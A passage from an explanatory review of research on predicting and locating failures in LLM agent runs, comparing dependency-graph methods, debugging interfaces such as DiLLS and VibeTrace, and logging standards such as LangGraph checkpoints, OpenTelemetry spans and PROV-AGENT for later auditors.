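The dependency measures improved prediction on three collections and didn't help on the other three. The first gain in the table comes from splitting individual runs at random between training and testing. The second comes from keeping all runs of the same task together, so the model is always tested on new tasks. The interval shows how much the first gain varies when different tasks are drawn at random from the collection.

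| Collection | Runs | Baseline ROC-AUC | Gain | Gain on new tasks | 95% interval, resampling tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (customer service) | 660 | 0.619 | +0.046 | +0.028 | −0.005 to +0.100 |
| SWE-agent (coding) | 600 | 0.628 | +0.085 | −0.011 | too few tasks |
| SWE-Gym (coding) | 376 | 0.663 | +0.142 | one run per task | +0.084 to +0.217 |
| OpenHands (coding) | 600 | 0.698 | −0.004 | 0.000 | −0.015 to +0.004 |
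| τ²-bench (customer service) | 278 | 0.722 | −0.015 | one run per task | −0.028 to −0.003 |
| AgentRewardBench (web) | 600 | 0.765 | −0.009 | −0.014 | −0.024 to +0.005 |

On SWE-agent, the gain disappears when the model has to predict failures on new tasks. The 600 runs cover only 35 tasks, and the agents solved only five of them at least once. A model that has seen several runs of a task can learn to recognise it and predict the usual result, without learning anything general about dependencies.

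SWE-Gym's gain is the only one whose interval stays above zero when Zhao resamples tasks. But much of it seems to come from run length. A logistic regression assumes a straight-line relation between each count and the log-odds of failure. If the true relation is curved, the dependency measures can help just because they divide by the number of steps. When Zhao added $1/n$ and $\log n$ to the baseline, the gain of 0.142 became a loss of 0.006. A more flexible model that used only the four counts scored 0.832, compared with 0.804 for logistic regression with both the counts and the dependency measures.

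The τ-bench gain is smaller but more robust. It persists on new tasks and after Zhao allows for a curved relation with length, although the interval from resampling tasks just includes zero. It falls from 0.046 to 0.018 when the baseline includes how often the agent read and changed data and which tools it called, all of which a flat log contains.

### Real edges against counterfeit ones

A gain over the baseline doesn't show that the edges connect the right steps. To test whether they do, Zhao replaced the real edges with several kinds of counterfeit and preregistered the analysis, recording the hypotheses before seeing the results. The main counterfeit, like the one in the booking example, preserves the order of the steps and how many earlier steps each one uses, but chooses those earlier steps at random.

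Zhao predicted that the real edges would score higher. The table gives the ROC-AUC with the four counts included.

| Collection | Real edges | Counterfeit edges | Chain | Real minus counterfeit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | 0.665 | 0.654 | 0.618 | +0.011 |
| SWE-agent | 0.713 | 0.710 | 0.595 | +0.003 |
| SWE-Gym | 0.804 | 0.811 | 0.827 | −0.007 |
| OpenHands | 0.695 | 0.693 | 0.698 | +0.002 |
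| τ²-bench | 0.706 | 0.713 | 0.715 | −0.006 |
| AgentRewardBench | 0.756 | 0.761 | 0.754 | −0.005 |

The average difference was −0.0003. Even on τ-bench, where the real edges had their largest lead, about 9% of 200 counterfeits did at least as well. Testing six collections gives six chances of a lucky result, and after Zhao corrected for this, none of the differences was significant.

Zhao also predicted that the real edges would beat the chain by more than 0.02 on most collections, but they did so on only two. The chain scored higher on three others, even though you can draw it without knowing what any step used.

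These results show that the four measures barely depend on whether the edges are right, but the edges could still be useful for other purposes. Only depth and blast can change between the real and counterfeit graphs, so the other two measures could never have shown an advantage for the real edges. The recovered edges may also be too rough to test the idea well, especially on τ-bench, where many of them probably don't represent reliance.

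The significance test also had little power. Zhao compared the real edges with only 25 counterfeits on every collection except τ-bench, so the result couldn't have passed the correction's strictest threshold even if the real edges had beaten all 25. But the other five differences were close to zero or negative, so more counterfeits probably wouldn't have changed the conclusion.

A richer model may get more information from the edges. Zhao also trained two graph neural networks, which learn from the whole graph instead of four summary numbers. In 11 of 12 comparisons, they did better with real edges than with counterfeits with the same total number of edges. But those counterfeits were a weaker test than the main one, because they didn't preserve how many earlier steps each step used.

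### Why RUPA found that the real graph wins

Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Sequence to Structure*, reached the opposite conclusion with RUPA, a method that predicts whether an agent run will fail. RUPA gives each step a risk score based on its own uncertainty and the risk of earlier steps. With the default settings, and leaving out a term for how closely the step follows the original task, the risk at step $t$ is

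$$R_t = U_t + 0.7\,G_t + 0.3\,M_t.$$

Here $U_t$ is the step's own uncertainty, $G_t$ is the weighted average risk of the earlier steps linked to it, and $M_t$ is an average over all earlier steps that gives recent ones more weight. Suppose a step looks safe on its own ($U_t = 0.1$) but is linked to risky earlier steps ($G_t = 0.8$), and $M_t = 0.4$. Its risk is 0.1 + 0.56 + 0.12 = 0.78. If a random graph links it to steps with an average risk of 0.4 instead, its risk falls to 0.50.

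GRADE tested the graph with one language model, MiniMax-M2.7, on three benchmarks. The average ROC-AUC was 0.718 with the full graph, 0.705 with half its edges removed, 0.681 with a random graph and 0.678 with no graph. The paper concludes that the improvement comes from meaningful dependencies.

The paper doesn't describe how the random graph was made, which matters because the method can greatly affect the result. On τ-bench, Zhao's real edges beat a random graph with the same number of edges by 0.051, but the stricter counterfeit by only 0.011. Most of the apparent benefit there therefore came from how many earlier steps each step used, not from which ones. RUPA's result might also shrink under a stricter test.

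An edge in RUPA can also mean that a step repeats an earlier action, or that an earlier tool response contained a word such as "error" or "timeout". A random graph mixes up these signals too. Repeated actions and error messages are useful warnings, but software could also find them in a flat log, without a graph.

Real edges can pass a strict test when people or software define them as part of the task. The coding benchmark *WEAVE* (2026) scores agents both with and without regard to the dependencies between parts of a task. Ignoring the dependencies raised scores by an average of 10.5 points. Shuffling the graph's labels while keeping its shape reduced that difference to 1.6 points. The true dependencies therefore matter for giving fair credit, but they describe the task rather than what an agent used during a run.

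Zhao also tested workflow graphs written in advance, using the public collection FLORA-Bench. Adding four measures of graph shape clearly improved failure prediction in two of eight groups, by 0.095 and 0.070. The edges in these graphs show how information was supposed to flow between agents, so none of GRADE's experiments tests dependencies declared by extra logging during a run.

### Does the pattern carry over to new collections?

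A developer may want to use a model trained on other people's runs to predict failures in a new pipeline. Zhao simulated this by training on five collections and testing on the sixth. The counts scored below chance (0.5) on τ-bench and SWE-Gym, because patterns linked to failure in the training data were linked to success there. The dependency measures alone scored above chance on all six collections, from 0.563 to 0.663.

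An earlier version of the paper, which first appeared in June 2026, treated this as evidence of a signal that carries over between kinds of agent. It argued that combining five collections would override a pattern found in only one. The current version, from October, withdraws that argument because a measure that predicts failure in one collection can keep its influence even if it is uninformative in the other four. The above-chance scores also depend on the statistical model. When a flexible curve replaced the straight line, the dependency measures fell below chance on four of the six collections.

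Zhao then repeated the counterfeit test in this setting. The model in the table uses both the counts and the dependency measures. The last column comes from a harder test in which the training data excludes all collections of the same kind as the one being tested. For example, a model tested on a coding collection trains only on customer-service and web runs.

| Collection | Real edges | Counterfeit edges | Difference | Difference, no similar collections |
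|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | 0.553 | 0.536 | +0.017 | +0.002 |
| SWE-agent | 0.691 | 0.689 | +0.002 | −0.003 |
| SWE-Gym | 0.590 | 0.481 | +0.109 | −0.036 |
| OpenHands | 0.696 | 0.697 | −0.002 | −0.001 |
| τ²-bench | 0.663 | 0.668 | −0.005 | −0.029 |
| AgentRewardBench | 0.643 | 0.594 | +0.049 | same training data |

The real edges did much better than the counterfeit ones on SWE-Gym, and this difference held after correction for testing six collections. The real edges also led on τ-bench and AgentRewardBench. Those leads held when Zhao resampled tasks, but not when Zhao tested how often random rewiring would do as well.

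The SWE-Gym result reversed once the training data contained no other coding runs. The score with real edges fell from 0.590 to 0.343, and counterfeit edges scored higher. After correction, real edges showed no advantage in any of the five collections with new training data. These models were also trained on fewer runs, so it isn't clear how much of the reversal came from the smaller training set rather than the lack of similar tasks.

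The June version concluded that each layer of the graph "earns its place". The October abstract instead advises researchers to compare any graph with a run-size baseline and a matched counterfeit before crediting its structure.

### Locating the faulty step

An appendix to *GRADE* tests whether the graph helps find a faulty step, using the 126 Who&When failures from generated systems. Who&When doesn't record what each step read or changed, so Zhao inferred the dependencies by assuming that each step used everything before it. Step 5 then has four incoming edges, step 6 has five, and so on. The number of incoming edges depends only on the step's position, so the edges add no information beyond the order of the log.

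Execution edges did slightly better. Zhao ranked the steps in each run using eight features, such as how active the agent was and how often it handed over control, and compared that ranking with one based on position alone.

| Ranking | Labelled step ranked first | Labelled step in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.9% | 34.6% |
| Position only | 15.9% | 51.6% |
| Execution features | 21.1% | 61.4% |

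Position is a strong baseline because 57% of the labelled errors are in the first third of the run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also found early errors in its own annotations, with the median error entering 18% of the way through. The top-three improvement over position holds up when Zhao resamples the runs, but the first-choice improvement might be due to chance. A more flexible model that used only position also ranked the labelled step first more often than the execution features did.

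After a run, Zhao's open-source tool *auditable* uses the graph to rank steps by their blast share and recommends that the developer review the highest one first. In the booking run, this would be the price lookup at step 1, which would make sense if the price had gone out of date. The tool's web page quotes the 61.4% result, but that result came from execution features, and no experiment in *GRADE* tests whether the step with the highest blast share is usually at fault.

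Another experiment suggests that inferred dependencies can make it harder to find the step where a failure occurred. *ASCon* (2026) trains a model to locate failures using a simple graph of agents and steps. When the researchers replaced the graph's edges with dependencies inferred by DeepSeek V4 Pro, accuracy at identifying the step fell by just over 6% on both coding and mathematics tasks, but accuracy at identifying the agent rose by about 3% on coding tasks. The researchers suspect that DeepSeek drew wrong or overly broad edges, which would do more harm when the goal is to find an exact step.

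Testing whether observed dependencies help would require runs with both recorded accesses and labelled errors. Zhao suggests using CodeTraceBench, a collection of coding runs that has both, if its step labels can be matched to the recorded accesses.

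## DiLLS and VibeTrace: do people find failures faster with a structured view?

The experiments described so far measured how well software predicts or locates failures. Many developers still read the traces of failed runs themselves, and a display that suits a language model may not suit a person. In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025), participants given failed runs with logs of about 6,400 and 7,200 words read for roughly ten minutes before trying any change.

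DiLLS and VibeTrace, both from 2026, replace the plain log with a structured view and test whether it helps people diagnose failures. DiLLS arranges a run as a hierarchy. VibeTrace draws the order of an agent's actions, with branches where the run divides. Neither paper clearly tests whether dependency edges help.

### How DiLLS arranges a run

*DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is designed for systems such as Magentic-One, in which a coordinating agent writes a plan and hands out the work. It shows a run at three levels. A plan contains actions, such as reading a document, and an action contains operations, such as opening a web page.

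The top level is a table with a row for each action. Each row shows whether the action succeeded, failed or never started, which agents worked on it, and which operations made progress. If the system abandoned one plan for another, an icon between the two opens the system's explanation of what went wrong. Clicking a progress mark opens a list of operations with short summaries, and clicking an operation opens the original log entry.

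Much of the information DiLLS shows isn't in an ordinary log. DiLLS prompts the system to assess its own plans and progress, and a language model summarises the operations. The progress marks therefore come from the system's assessment of its own work, which can be wrong. In one of the runs used in the study, the agents had to compare two counts from a table in a 2001 article. Under their first plan, they found the article's web address but not the counts. They got no further under the next plan, but the system still marked it as progress. A participant noticed that nothing had changed, opened the details, and concluded that the agents hadn't taken the earlier plan's findings into account. A developer who trusted the mark might have skipped that part of the run.

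### More failures in 20 minutes

Sheng and colleagues chose four GAIA questions that Magentic-One had answered wrongly. Twelve developers each diagnosed one failed run with DiLLS and a different one with a control version, which showed a chronological log instead of the structured views. They had 20 minutes for each run. The researchers rotated the runs so that three developers examined each one with DiLLS and three others examined it with the control.

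| Measure | Chronological log | DiLLS |
|---|---|---|
| Failures reported per person | 2.25 | 3.67 |
| Share found by only one of three reviewers | 50% | 17% |
| Share found by two | 30% | 25% |
| Share found by all three | 20% | 58% |
| Confidence, out of 5 | 3.42 | 4.50 |

The differences in failures reported and in confidence were both statistically significant (p < 0.05). Participants also rated the work as less demanding with DiLLS. Because everyone had the same 20 minutes, the study shows that people reported more failures in that time, but not how quickly they reached the root cause.

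Sheng and colleagues asked participants for evidence and proposed fixes, but didn't compare the diagnoses with a known cause or test the fixes. Some of the extra failures may therefore be mistakes, or symptoms of a failure already on the list. A developer who listed four consequences of an error would score four times as high as one who named only the step that caused it.

The higher agreement is some evidence that the extra failures were real, but it seems to be agreement on kinds of failure rather than on individual failures. The researchers sorted the reports into four kinds: impractical plans, skipped actions, badly assigned operations, and operations that failed. Participants reported about 44 failures with DiLLS (12 × 3.67), but the percentages in the table fit a total of 12 items, seven of which all three reviewers found. For the log, the percentages fit ten items, two of which all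 three found. Two people who blamed different plans in the same run might therefore count as agreeing.

Agreement also tends to rise when people report more. By these counts, the average reviewer named 2.4 of the four kinds with DiLLS and 1.4 with the log. If reviewers had picked kinds at random at those rates, all three would have agreed on about 23% of the items with DiLLS and 6% with the log. They actually agreed much more often, on 58% and 20%. But DiLLS showed all three reviewers the same status marks, and they may have reported a marked failure whether or not it affected the answer.

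DiLLS helped most with impractical plans and skipped actions. To spot a skipped action in a log, a reader has to scroll back and forth between the plan and later messages, as one participant complained. The table shows the plan and its progress together, so the layout probably explains part of this gain.

### How VibeTrace draws and forks a run

Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, built VibeTrace on the coding agent OpenCode. VibeTrace draws each subtask as a chain of icons from the user's request to the outcome, with an icon for each action, such as reading a file, writing code or running a command. Slower actions have larger icons, and failed actions have red ones. Clicking an icon opens the matching part of the conversation, and hovering over it shows the action's inputs and outputs.

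A user can also fork the run at any earlier action, add an instruction and let the agent continue from there. VibeTrace draws the new attempt as a branch beside the old one. One participant asked for a web application that suggests meals, and the agent chose a visual style without consulting them. The participant forked the run just before the coding began and told the agent to settle the design first. The agent then asked about the design and still had the earlier discussion of features. A developer could use the same function for a rerun check.

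Yan and colleagues say the arrows show both temporal and causal dependencies. But they define a trace as a sequence of actions with their states, outputs and times, and give no rule for deciding whether one action depended on another. It is therefore safer to treat the arrows as execution edges.

In another participant's run, the agent compared two ways of building a chat interface and then failed to produce a web page with the results. VibeTrace marked three actions in red. One was a web search that hit a usage limit, which did no harm because the later searches worked. The other two happened because the agent didn't have the tool for writing files. It first tried to save its notes through a shell command that was too long, then called an unavailable tool. The red marks narrowed the search to three actions, but the participant learned the cause by opening the final node, which contained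 the agent's own explanation.

### Ten multiple-choice questions

To test the display, Yan and colleagues took excerpts from ten real coding sessions and wrote a multiple-choice question about each. The questions were about what the agent had done, where an error was, or what had caused it. Twenty people with experience of coding agents answered five questions using VibeTrace and five using OpenCode's ordinary terminal output. For each excerpt, half the group used VibeTrace and half used the terminal output.

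Participants answered 95% of questions correctly with VibeTrace, compared with 76% with the terminal output, and took an average of 44.0 seconds per question instead of 99.7. Both differences were statistically significant. Each person answered five questions per format, so the gain in accuracy is about one more correct answer per person.

These questions had known answers, so the study is better evidence of correct diagnosis than the number of failures reported with DiLLS. But it was also an easier test, because each question told participants what to look for and gave them a set of possible answers, which a developer with a failed run doesn't have. The paper reports results for each question but doesn't group the questions by kind, so it isn't clear how much VibeTrace helped participants find root causes.

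The quiz didn't involve forking, and no experiment compared people who forked a failed run with people who started again. A benchmark test used automatic feedback instead of human corrections. VibeTrace turned that feedback into reusable instructions, which raised the agent's success rate on 20 new coding tasks from 65% to 68%, or three more successes in 100 attempts (five per task).

### Four smaller studies

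AGDebugger, the tool in Epperson and colleagues' study, lets a developer edit an earlier message between agents, reset the agents to that point and run them again. *Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) draws a coding agent's run as a graph in which repeated commands share a node. *Graph of Trace* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate language model to build a dependency graph while a scientific agent works. *TraceView* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) splits each step of a program-repair agent into a thought, an action and a result, and lets users label the relations between them.

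| Tool | People | Comparison | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGDebugger, diagnosis | 6 | the tool without resets or an overview | quality of error descriptions | equally good |
| AGDebugger, repair | 8 | none | reached the right answer within 30 minutes | 2 of 8 |
| Graphectory Viewer | 5 | command-line viewer | correct answers to search tasks | 84% against 8% |
| Graph of Trace | 5 experts, 7 cases | raw logs and code | usability rating | 4.29 against 2.51 out of 5 |
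| TraceView | 5 | raw logs, from participants' impressions | agreement that it was more efficient | median 5 out of 5 |

In AGDebugger's repair test, only two participants got the agents to the right answer, even though participants received a list of known errors. Both edited early messages. One told the agents to sort a table before reading from it, and the other told them to write code instead of searching the web. Of the 24 edits participants made, 14 made an instruction more specific. Because language models can respond differently each time, participants often couldn't tell whether an edit had worked. Epperson and colleagues suggest running the same edit several times, which would also make a rerun check more reliable.

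Graphectory Viewer's large gain comes from tasks that suit its display. For instance, participants searched 25 runs for one that repeated a command at least 20 times. The graph merges the repetitions into one node, which makes them easy to see, but a short script could also count them. Everyone also used the command-line viewer first, so they had practised the tasks before they used the graph. Jyu and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

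Graph of Trace is the only one of these four tools that builds a graph specifically from dependencies between subtasks. Experts judged 120 of 125 edges correct, but this figure appears to cover only the edges the model drew, not ones it missed. Gao and colleagues report that the model sometimes failed to connect parallel experiments to the final report, and sometimes attached a new line of work to the end of an unrelated one. The second error would make readers think that independent steps had depended on each other.

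The usability ratings for Graph of Trace are also hard to interpret. In all seven cases, the raw logs' rating is exactly 40%, 60% or 80% of the graph's rating, and one log rating is 0.8, which is below the scale's minimum of 1. The experts may have rated the logs as a fraction of the graph's usability instead of rating them separately.

TraceView's participants found its graph easier to scan than raw logs, but their ratings of whether they could interpret it without guessing ranged from 1 to 5, with a median of 4. Nodes had names such as "T0" and "A0", and participants wanted short summaries instead. The arrows alone evidently didn't explain the run. Zhu and Pu found much the same when they gave models a graph without the contents of its steps.

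### Structure, summaries, red marks or a weak control

DiLLS and VibeTrace each changed several things at once, so their gains may not come from the structure. Highlighting failed commands in red could explain much of VibeTrace's advantage on questions about where an error occurred, and a plain text log could do that too. Highlighting helps less when nothing fails visibly, as in the Lisbon run, where every step finishes normally and VibeTrace would have no failed action to mark.

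Summaries written by a language model are another possible cause. Joshi (2026), in *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, compared three ways of presenting failures to ten developers and ten people in other jobs. The three were the raw trace, the trace with an explanation from a general-purpose chatbot, and a report from Joshi's own system with a flow graph, a written explanation and recommended fixes.

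| Measure | Raw trace | Trace and chatbot explanation | Full report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers: root cause identified | 42% | 68% | 89% |
| Developers: minutes needed | 8.4 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Developers: confidence, out of 7 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Others: root cause identified | 18% | 52% | 76% |
| Others: minutes needed | 12.8 | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| Others: confidence, out of 7 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 5.6 |

For developers, the chatbot's explanation alone produced 26 of the 47 points gained between the raw trace and the full report. The other 21 could have come from the graph, a better explanation or the recommendations. Most participants said the diagrams were very helpful, but the study didn't test a report without them. Each person saw only one failure in each format. Because the report stated a root cause, participants could answer correctly by repeating it.

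Developers don't always trust such explanations. Before building VibeTrace, Yan and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of coding agents, mostly software engineers. They questioned the reliability of summaries written by agents, because these described what an agent claimed to have done without evidence they could verify. They preferred a display based on recorded actions. DiLLS uses language models to produce its status marks and summaries, but users can reach the original log entries in one or two clicks.

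The control displays were also weak. DiLLS used a chronological log as its control, and VibeTrace used raw terminal output. Neither study gave the control group the same summaries or error marks in well-organised text, so neither shows how much the structured view itself added.

### The closest tests of a graph

No study of agent runs isolates the graph, but two studies of how people check a language model's reasoning come closer. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, asked 125 people to find planted errors in solutions to school mathematics problems. Each person checked ten solutions in one of four formats:

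| Format | Accuracy | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | about 60 |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5% | about 60 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 57.9 |

The graph's nodes were numbers from the problem and results calculated from them, and its edges were the operations that connected them. These edges show dependencies, as a task graph's do, so the test is more relevant to task graphs than its subject suggests. The interactive text showed one step at a time, gave each quantity its own colour and added a summary of the problem. It improved on plain text by 7.1 points, and the graph improved on it by 12.1. The 5.0-point difference between the graph and the interactive text could be due to chance, since there were only about 31 people per format. The solutions had only four to seven steps, so the test doesn't show how readable a graph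 of a long agent run would be.

*Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison. Its software generates an argument as a map of claims and objections, then displays it either as a graph or as text with headings and bullet points. The full wording is the same in both. In the study, 204 people answered logic puzzles, read a language model's argument for an answer, and could then change their own answer. Some of the arguments supported a wrong answer.

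On text-based puzzles, people were 14 percentage points less likely to follow a wrong argument when they saw it as a graph. The benefit came from the hard puzzles, where people were 20 points less likely to follow the wrong argument and 18 points more likely to replace the wrong answer with the right one. The graph didn't help on easy puzzles. On picture puzzles, people corrected wrong answers 23 points less often when they saw the graph. Wang and colleagues suggest that an abstract graph doesn't help people check details they have to see in the picture.

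Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the arrows, because the graph version also shortened the text in each node until the user hovered over it, coloured the arrows to show support or objection, and let users collapse branches. But the text version was well organised and contained the same information, so a weak control or different content can't explain the result.

A structured display can also help without arrows. In *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025), four experts tried three early displays of a model's written reasoning: a timeline, a set of nested blocks, and a diagram of nodes joined by arrows. One expert liked the arrows, but the others preferred the timeline and the blocks. Felder and colleagues dropped the diagram because it offered no advantage in dense traces, where arrows crossed and readers had to search for the next step. In the main study, 18 people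 understood the reasoning better with either remaining display than with raw text, and found it less effort to follow. Written reasoning rarely branches, though, so the arrows would have shown little beyond the order of the steps. They might be more useful in agent runs with parallel subtasks.

Researchers could test the effect of dependency edges by planting errors in several agent runs and showing every participant the same steps, summaries and error marks, but showing the edges to only half of the participants.

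### Did greater confidence come with greater accuracy?

DiLLS made people more confident, but the study had no ground truth, so it isn't clear whether they were also more accurate. The VibeTrace quiz measured accuracy but not confidence. Among the studies of agent failures, only Joshi reports both. Developers' confidence nearly doubled when they had the full report instead of the raw trace, and their accuracy at finding the root cause slightly more than doubled.

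Those averages don't show what happens when the report is wrong. Joshi's system first uses a language model to classify the failure, and the model misclassified six of the 32 failures in the dataset. A developer who becomes more confident in a wrong diagnosis could spend longer on the wrong repair. Testing this would require comparing people's confidence when the report is right with their confidence when it is wrong.

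People's preferences are also a poor guide to how well a display works. In AGDebugger's diagnosis test, five of the six participants preferred the full version, mainly because they could edit messages, but their error descriptions were no better with it. In the *Graphionale* study, people were less satisfied with the graph on the word puzzles, although it helped them reject wrong arguments. On the picture puzzles, they found the graph more helpful than the text but made worse decisions with it.

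## LangGraph, OpenTelemetry and Graph Harness: records for a later auditor

A developer debugging a failed run can usually rerun the pipeline or ask whoever wrote it, but an auditor who arrives months later may have only the record. Suppose the Lisbon traveller demands a refund, and an outside auditor has to establish what the pipeline planned, what it did, and whether the record is complete.

The auditor needs the plan to judge the steps. If the plan passed the six-hour limit to the search agent, some step failed to carry it out, but if the plan left the limit out, every step may have followed its instructions. The auditor also needs each step's input and output, and a record of which earlier step supplied the input, to establish what the pipeline did.

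Completeness is harder to establish because a missing entry may leave no sign. Numbering the entries reveals a gap in the middle, but if a crash loses the last three of 20, the first 17 look like a complete run. To detect that loss, the auditor needs something to compare the record with, such as the plan or the model provider's invoices.

Someone may also have altered an entry. To help detect this, each entry can include a hash, a short code computed from the entry before it. If someone changes an entry, it no longer matches the hash in the next one. This works only if someone outside the company keeps a copy of the latest hash, since the company could otherwise recompute them all.

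### What LangGraph saves

LangGraph, made by the company LangChain, is a framework for writing a pipeline as a graph. The graph's nodes are functions that read and update a shared state, a set of named values such as the request and the brief. According to LangChain's *Checkpointers*, LangGraph can save a snapshot of this state, called a checkpoint, after each round of execution. All the nodes due in a round run together. The checkpoint also contains the time, what the nodes wrote, which nodes run next, and a reference to the previous checkpoint.

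A two-node version of the Lisbon pipeline would produce four checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | Saved state | Runs next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty | the start marker |
| 2 | request | write the brief |
| 3 | request, brief | pick the sights |
| 4 | request, brief, sights | nothing |

An auditor can compare the second and third checkpoints and see that the six-hour limit in the request is missing from the brief. A flat log with the same contents would show this too.

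At the third checkpoint, both the request and the brief were available to the node that picks the sights, but a checkpoint has no field to show which values a node read. The node may have read both and failed to apply the limit, or it may have read only the brief and so never received the limit. The auditor would have to look at the program's code to find out, and the standard fields don't identify which version of the code ran.

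This also makes it hard to establish the plan. A checkpoint lists only the nodes that run next. The rest of the graph is in the code, which the developers may have changed since the run.

### Replaying from a checkpoint

LangChain's *Use time-travel* explains how a developer can rerun part of a pipeline. To repeat the choice of sights, the developer lists the saved checkpoints, finds the one where that node runs next, and starts the graph from there with no new input. LangGraph keeps the saved brief and reruns everything after it, including model calls and requests to outside services.

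The repeated calls may return different results, so a replay doesn't show what happened in the original run. An auditor should also be careful about starting a replay, because replaying a run that booked a hotel could book it again.

In a rerun check, the developer can correct the brief before continuing. LangGraph saves the correction as a new checkpoint that branches from the old one and leaves the original history intact. It labels the new checkpoint "update". An auditor needs this label to distinguish the developer's edit from the pipeline's own output, because LangGraph also attributes the edited value to one of the nodes. Someone who can edit the database directly can still alter this history.

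The history can also have gaps. LangGraph's fastest saving mode writes nothing until the run ends. The other two modes save during the run, but in the JavaScript version, even the safest lets later steps start before it finishes saving earlier ones. In every mode, if the process crashes before the first checkpoint reaches storage, the run looks as if it never started. LangChain advises developers who need to tell such a crash from a run that never started to record each request somewhere else before starting the run.

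### Nested spans in OpenTelemetry

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. Its basic unit is the span, which covers one operation and has a name, a start and end time, and usually a parent. As OpenTelemetry's *Traces* explains, a child span is a sub-operation of its parent. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds standard names for what agents do, such as "invoke_agent" for running an agent, "chat" for a model call and "execute_tool" for a tool call. Part of the Lisbon run could look like this:

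- Plan a day in Lisbon
  - invoke_agent: planner
    - chat: write the brief
  - invoke_agent: search
    - chat: choose a search query
    - execute_tool: web search

Nesting records which operation called which, so its edges are execution edges. The planner and the search agent are both children of the main program because that program called them. No edge connects the two, even though the search agent relied on the planner's brief. The tree would have the same shape if the search agent had ignored the brief and worked from the original request.

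Developers can add the missing connection themselves. OpenTelemetry's *Overview* describes links between causally related spans, such as from a step that merges several results to the steps that produced them. A link from the search to the brief would be a declared edge in Zhao's sense. But links are optional, and the conventions for agent and tool spans have no attribute that identifies the earlier step whose output an operation used.

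Recording the contents of each step is optional too. According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, recording software should leave out instructions, model inputs and model outputs unless a developer opts in, because this data is often large and sensitive. Tool arguments and results are also left out by default. An auditor might therefore learn that a web search took two seconds and finished without an error, but not what the agent searched for. For busy production systems, the conventions recommend storing the text separately, with tighter access controls, and putting a reference to it in the span.

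When content recording is switched on, a model call's logged input includes the earlier messages and tool results the model received. An auditor could see whether the six-hour limit was among them. This would rule out some dependencies, as TraceElephant's recorded inputs do, but wouldn't show which parts of the input influenced the answer.

The OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI are still changing. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that they moved to their own repository in June 2026 and that, as of 21 August, they had gained a span for planning but were still marked "Development" and had no official release. An auditor comparing runs from different months may therefore find different field names, and needs to know which version each pipeline used.

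### PROV and PROV-AGENT: what each output came from

PROV is a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard for recording where data came from. It has three main classes: entities, which are pieces of data; activities, which are processes; and agents, which are the people or software responsible. It records that an activity "used" one entity and "generated" another. In the Lisbon run, writing the brief used the request and generated the brief, and picking the sights used the brief and generated a list. An auditor can follow these relations from the list back to the request, which OpenTelemetry's nesting doesn't allow.

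*PROV-AGENT* extends the standard with classes for AI agents, tool executions, model calls, prompts and responses. Developers add a one-line marker to each tool's code and send model calls through a wrapper. While the pipeline runs, the software records inputs, outputs, and the model's name, provider and settings.

Its developers at Oak Ridge and Argonne National Laboratories demonstrated it on a planned workflow for a metal 3D printer. Sensors measure each layer of a part as it is printed, and a physics model predicts the effects of several possible settings for the next layer. An agent using GPT-4o picks a setting based on the predictions' scores and its own earlier decisions, so a bad choice can affect many later layers. The record lets a user ask what data led to a decision and which later outputs the decision affected. The demonstration was preliminary because the live connection between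 the sensors and the simulation was still under development.

PROV-AGENT traces information better than the default records of LangGraph or OpenTelemetry, but its edges don't show which part of a prompt affected the response. If a prompt contains both the request and the brief, the record shows only that the model call used the prompt. A tool whose code lacks the marker may leave no entry, so a connected graph can still be incomplete. PROV-AGENT can record a plan as an agent's response, but it has no class for plan versions, which an auditor would need to match actions to the plan in force at the time.

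### Graph Harness: a fixed plan for every action

Graph Harness, a design published in April 2026, addresses that last problem. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* argues that most agents can't provide a reliable record of their plans. In a plain agent loop, one model repeatedly reads everything that has happened so far and chooses the next action. Any plan is just text in the model's context, and the model can revise it without saving the old version.

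Of the 70 open-source agent projects the paper surveyed, 42 (60%) used such a loop. This figure counts projects rather than users, so it doesn't show what share of real agent runs lack a fixed plan. But an auditor can't assume there is a plan to check the actions against.

Graph Harness defines a plan as

$$\Pi = (\text{id},\ \text{version},\ V,\ E,\ \sigma,\ \kappa).$$

Here $V$ is the set of nodes, $E$ the set of dependency edges, $\sigma$ the settings for each node, and $\kappa$ the requirements for the plan's output. Once execution starts, none of these can change within a version, so any change to the graph's structure requires a new one. If a node fails, the system retries it, then tries a local patch, and writes a new plan only if both fail.

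Suppose version 1 of the Lisbon plan includes four sights, and the schedule fails a check because it is too long. Version 2 adds a node that removes a sight, followed by a second scheduling node. If every log entry includes its plan's version number, the auditor can see that the first schedule followed version 1 and the second followed version 2. If the system kept only the latest plan, the auditor might think that the first scheduler had skipped the new node.

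A fixed plan also helps an auditor check whether the record is complete. Graph Harness gives nodes a defined set of final states, so an auditor could look for the final state of each node in a version of the plan. A node without one would point to a crash or a missing entry. This check wouldn't reveal an unlogged action inside a node, such as an extra web search. The design also leaves distributed logging and storage that survives a crash to future work.

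These controls make the system less flexible. Subtasks in Graph Harness can't expand recursively into their own graphs, as they can in ROMA. The system also rules out returning to a parent task to repair a failure, which is roughly how *Atomic Task Graph* recovers, and it can't run rival approaches at the same time and stop when one succeeds. The software repair example in the Graph Harness paper seems to need this last feature, because it tries two patches in parallel and keeps whichever works first.

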